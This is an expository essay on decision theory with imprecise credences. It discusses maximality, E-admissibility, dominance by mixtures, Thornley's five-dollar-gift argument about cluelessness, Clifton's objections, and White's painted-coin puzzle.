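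Pearce's lemma covers a finite number of options, and Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extended it to infinite sets of options that are compact (roughly, sets with no missing edges). The result also requires the representor to contain its own endpoints and every weighted average of its members. Suppose that it contained only two functions, one giving X a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1, and that the sure option saved 60 people. The sure 60 is not best on either function, because one of the bets saves 100 on each. But no mixture of the bets dominates it, because none saves more than 50 on both functions. If we add the averages, the representor includes a function that gives X a probability of 0.5. The sure 60 is best on that function, so it is no longer an exception to the result.

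Troffaes gives an example with smaller stakes. Among his six bets on a coin with a 28% to 70% chance of heads, maximality permits the one that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin falls, but E-admissibility doesn't. Two of the other bets can be combined in a lottery, with a 20% chance of the bet that pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails and an 80% chance of the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The lottery's expected payoff is 2.40 whichever way the coin falls. Troffaes suggests that a person should perhaps not take the 2.35. He also shows that no mixture can dominate an E-admissible option.

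If every mixture is always available, the two rules permit the same choices, and Walley thought it reasonable to assume that every mixture is available. Levi replies that nobody could then ever face a choice between just two options, and he thinks people usually cannot randomise freely. Bradley asks why an option should be unacceptable in one set of options because it would be unacceptable in a larger set. Someone with a coin and time to toss it has the larger set, so the objection has little force in Thornley's example. It has more force when nobody can say what the relevant mixture is.

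### The five-dollar gift

Pearce's result seems to make DiGiovanni's conclusion much easier to refute, because a critic only has to find one action that isn't best on any function in a person's representor, rather than two real actions of which one dominates the other. Thornley claims that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is such an action. He takes the functions in a person's representor to be the ones she could settle on after ideal reflection on the evidence she already has. For the gift to be best on one of them, she would have to conclude from reflection alone that $5 does more good than either $4.99 or $5.01. Thornley finds it hard to see how she could conclude this unless she came to believe in a threshold that $5 reaches and $4.99 doesn't, and beyond which an extra cent is wasted.

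A commenter pointed out a gap in this test. An option is nowhere best only if, on every function, something else is strictly better, and Thornley had argued only that $5 would never be strictly better than both neighbouring amounts. If a cent makes no difference, all three gifts may tie for best. Thornley conceded that the test fails. He had assumed that if an option is never uniquely best and is sometimes not best, some mixture must be at least as good on every function and better on at least one. In his own example, a sure 50 lives would be a counterexample. It ties with the two bets when p is 0.5 and is worse than one of them at every other value, but any mixture that is better than 50 on some functions is worse on others.

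The gap is wider than this concession suggests, because a person can think that $5 is the best amount without believing in a threshold. Suppose that a gift of x dollars is worth kx − x²/2, so that each extra dollar does slightly less good than the last. The best gift is then k dollars. If k could be anything from 0 to 10, every amount in that range is uniquely best among gifts to this charity on some function. When k is 5, a gift of $5 is worth 12.5, and gifts of $4.99 and $5.01 are worth 12.49995 each. If every dollar did the same amount of good, a coin toss between $4.99 and $5.01 would be worth the same as $5. The toss would be worth more only if each extra dollar did more good than the last.

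Thornley's argument now depends on a harder question, whether reflection could lead her to judge that the $5 gift has the highest expected value of everything she could do, or ties for it. He still thinks it couldn't. He may be right, since the gift would have to do at least as well as every other charity and every other use of five dollars on a single probability function. But a representor as wide as DiGiovanni's contains many functions that nobody has examined, so it is hard to be sure that none of them ranks the gift first.

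### A rule for clueless choosers

Thornley proposes that it is wrong to choose an option that is neither best nor tied for best on any function, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best on at least one function. The second part holds because, on the function where an option S is uniquely best, every other option is worth less than S, and so is every mixture involving other options, since a mixture is worth the average of its parts. So nothing dominates S. The rule doesn't cover options that sometimes tie for best but are never uniquely best, such as the coin toss, which ties with both bets when p is 0.5 and is worth less than one of them at every other value of p.

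Thornley suggests that a person can follow the rule by starting from the probabilities she would give if forced to name exact ones, then choosing the option with the highest expected value given those probabilities. If several options tie, she can break the tie by shifting a probability slightly, say from 80% to 79.999%. Thornley remarked that this takes clueless people "almost back to where we began", to picking a probability function and maximising expected value.

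One commenter objected that a Bayesian takes the option she judges best and has to use the same function every time, whereas someone following Thornley's rule may use one function today and another tomorrow. Thornley agreed that he had perhaps overstated the similarity. The difference matters because switching functions between her two bets cost Sally $5.

The rule also lets a person choose however she likes among the sole winners, which creates a problem. Suppose the sure option saves 60 people, and that it and each bet are sole winners on different functions. As another commenter noticed, a coin toss between the two bets is worth 50, and the sure 60 dominates it. So she may bet on X or against X, but she may not let a coin decide which. If she plans to pick one of the bets on a whim and thinks she is equally likely to pick either, her plan is also worth 50, and she should take the sure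 60 instead.

### A mixture that nobody can name

Even if the $5 gift is nowhere best, the mixture that dominates it could be a lottery over a huge number of actions, each with its own exact probability. Thornley admits that a person might perform this mixture by luck but couldn't reliably choose it. One commenter argued that an option is impermissible only if the option that dominates it is available, and that a person has to find a mixture before it can count against another option.

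Thornley replies with a case in which someone is choosing between A and B, neither of which dominates the other. She remembers that when she faced the same choice before, she noticed an option C that dominated B but not A, though she can't remember what C was. It seems wrong for her to choose B. The commenter shared this reaction and withdrew the flat denial, but remained doubtful that an option nobody can choose should affect what a person may do.

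The example is persuasive because the person knows that she once found C. A donor has never found the mixture that beats her $5 gift, and her only reason to believe it exists is the disputed claim that the gift is nowhere best. Even if the mixture exists, Thornley's rule wouldn't lead her to it, because the rule requires her to choose a sole winner, which needn't dominate the gift. In the original case, someone who gives up the sure life for the bet on X has chosen permissibly, but she still has no reason to think the bet is better.

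### Thin support

Clifton, one of the competition's judges, called the argument "really neat" but said it hadn't moved him much on cluelessness. According to Aldred and Tremlett, his main reason is that being the sole winner on one function is "a very thin form of support". Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause is best. He doesn't want such weak support to override other plausible moral views.

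Suppose option B is worth 100 on one function and −100 on another, C is worth the reverse, and A, which ordinary morality strongly recommends, is worth −1 on both. On every function, including averages of these two, at least one of B and C is worth 0 or more, so A is never the best option. Thornley's rule therefore forbids A on impartial grounds and permits B, although B might be 99 units worse than A. Clifton thinks that A should at least be permissible once ordinary morality counts too.

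Thornley agrees. He says that refusing to push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five others is also wrong on purely impartial grounds, but can still be permissible all things considered. So he and Clifton don't disagree about the argument itself. But Clifton's objection greatly reduces its practical importance, because a rule that excludes options on such slight grounds will often be overridden by other considerations. Thornley's rule also gives a single function the power that Vinding objected to in maximality.

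### After the coin lands

Suppose the chooser tosses the coin and it lands heads. Her plan is now to bet on X, which is worth less than one life on some functions and more than 99 on others. If she can still save one person for sure, she no longer prefers the bet to doing that. She wouldn't have had a preference after tails either. Clifton thinks that nobody should have to prefer a mixture of A and B to C if she prefers neither A nor B to C. He calls it an unfortunate feature of dominance that it requires this, and says he has no repair he is happy with.

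Thornley offers a possible counterexample. Suppose A gives a benefit to Amy, and B and C both give the same benefit to Bobby. An impartial person doesn't prefer either A or B to C, but she may prefer tossing a coin between A and B to C because that is fairer. This doesn't help much, because the coin in the rescue case is attractive only for the expected number of lives saved, not for its fairness.

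He also points out that dominance has even stranger consequences. Suppose each bet saves 1,000 people if it wins, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. A lottery gives a 99% chance of saving nobody and a 0.5% chance of each bet. Its expected value is five lives on every function, so it dominates saving one person for sure. Yet she would not prefer any of its three possible results to saving one person for sure, and the most likely result, saving nobody, is clearly worse.

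The two closed boxes raised a similar problem, and the answer there was that a person who looks only at her later lack of preference ignores how much she would gain or lose. If p is 0.005, heads leaves her with a bet worth half a life less than the sure option, and tails leaves her with one worth 98.5 lives more. The average gain is 49 lives, and it is the same on every other credence function. Once the coin has landed, she knows which half of the package she has, and the other half can no longer make up for it.

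But in the rescue case she can change her mind after the toss. If she goes back to the sure life whichever way the coin lands, she will have saved one person. The plan saves 50 people in expectation only if she acts on the result. Maximality permits her to act on it, just as it permitted Sally to keep to her plan, but doesn't require her to.

### White's painted coin

In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, a coin toss affects a person's credence in the same way it affected the chooser's preference. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* tells the story with two characters, Mark and Jack. Mark knows that a coin is fair but has no idea whether a claim, Q, is true. Jack knows whether Q is true. He paints the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, writes "Q" on one side and "not Q" on the other, and tells Mark that the true claim is on the heads side. Then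 he tosses the coin, and it lands with "Q" facing up.

Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if Q is true, so his credences in the two must match. Before the toss, his credence in heads was exactly 0.5 and his credence in Q covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The painted face gives him no evidence about Q, so his credence in Q shouldn't change. His credence in heads must therefore widen to the same range.

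He gets the same result if he updates each function separately. On a function that gives Q a probability of x, the probability that Q is true and the coin lands heads is ½x, and the probability that Q is false and it lands tails is ½(1 − x). Only these two possibilities remain, and their probabilities add up to ½, so the updated probability of heads is x.

Mark's credence in heads would have widened in the same way if the other face had landed up. According to van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, a rational person's present credence should match the one she knows she will rationally have later. So Mark should apparently have a credence of 0 to 1 in heads before the toss, although he knows that the coin is fair. White concludes that Mark's credence in Q can't be imprecise.

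Joyce replies that Mark would not end up in the same state in both cases. If "Q" lands up, the functions that were confident of Q become confident of heads, and if "not Q" lands up, they become confident of tails. Topey grants this but argues that it doesn't matter. Suppose Mark knows that he will be 50% confident tomorrow that Amanda was at his party, but not whether he will learn that she was with Becky or with Carl. He should be 50% confident now, however different the two states of mind would otherwise be.

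That seems right for exact credences, because a single number fixes what a bet on Amanda is worth. A range doesn't, since the red bet and the black bet plus 10 both range from 40 to 70 but have different values on almost every credence function. Topey also proves that Joyce has to count Mark's credences in Q and in "not Q" as different from the start, although both run from 0 to 1. A defender of ranges can accept that, because Mark isn't indifferent between a bet on Q and an equal bet against it. Adding a dollar to one wouldn't settle his choice.

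A bet that pays 100 on heads shows how close White's puzzle is to Thornley's case. If the coin lands with "Q" up, the bet pays if Q is true, and if it lands with "not Q" up, the bet pays if Q is false. The two faces are equally likely to land up, so betting on heads is the same gamble as tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on Q or against it. The bet is worth 50 on every function before Mark sees the coin, and afterwards its value ranges from 0 to 100 depending on the function.

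Joyce is therefore right that Mark's credences don't contradict each other, but Mark's behaviour is still odd. He prefers the bet on heads to a sure 45, and he knows he will lose this preference as soon as he looks. If he doesn't trust himself to stay with the bet, he has a reason not to look, although looking is free.

### Enlarging the representor

Clifton tentatively suggested a repair he calls "rectangularising", which enlarges the representor until a person's expectations match what she expects them to be later. In the rescue case, this means adding functions on which the probability of X depends on how the coin lands. On one of them, X has a probability of 0.005 if the coin lands heads and 0.995 if it lands tails. The plan has her bet on X after heads and against X after tails, so on this function she ends up with a bet worth only half a life either way. The plan therefore no longer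 dominates the sure life, and she has no preference before or after the toss.

A drawback of the repair is that the person now has to ignore the fact that the coin toss is better according to every original function. Clifton himself worries that the repair may create too much imprecision. Thornley objects that ideal reflection would never convince anyone that a fair coin and X are so closely connected, so it is hard to see why functions that connect them should limit what she may do. Clifton answers that the added functions needn't describe her beliefs and could just represent how she chooses.

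In White's puzzle, the same repair would add a function on which Q is almost certainly false if "Q" lands up and almost certainly true if "not Q" does. The true claim is on the heads side, so this function gives heads a probability near 0. Mark would then be permitted to take a sure 1 over a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. White argued that imprecise credences lead to this kind of absurdity, and with the repair, their defenders would have to accept it. Losing a preference after a toss is a smaller problem, especially for someone who can commit herself in advance.

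### What a third option can settle

When a donor has only two options, mixing them doesn't make them comparable. A coin toss between malaria nets and granted wishes is worth the average of the two on every function, so it beats the nets only on functions where the wishes also do.

Adding options can rule out doing nothing. Suppose one project is worth 10 on one function and −4 on another, and a second project is worth the reverse. Each is incomparable with doing nothing. But if half the money does half the good, dividing it equally between them is worth 3 on both functions and on every average of the two, so it is better than doing nothing. Thornley credits Michael St Jules with a similar point about portfolios of projects. Someone who can divide her money like this doesn't need to flip a coin, so her preference doesn't disappear later.

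This works only if, on every function, at least one project is better than doing nothing. If both projects are worth −4 on a third function, doing nothing is best on that function and no option dominates it. When projects are meant to shape the far future, it is hard to rule out a function on which they all backfire. One commenter on Thornley's essay described a worst case in which doing nothing is almost always the only best option on some function, but added that this would depend on the details. Another noted that the wider a person's representor is, the fewer options are best on no function, so the rule excludes the fewest options when she is most clueless.

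This limit doesn't apply to the rescue case because its two bets are exact opposites, so one must be good when the other is bad. In such choices, a person can reject an option that maximality would permit, although her choice among the remaining options may still be arbitrary. In the rescue case, she shouldn't choose to save one person for sure, but her evidence gives her no reason to bet on X rather than against it.
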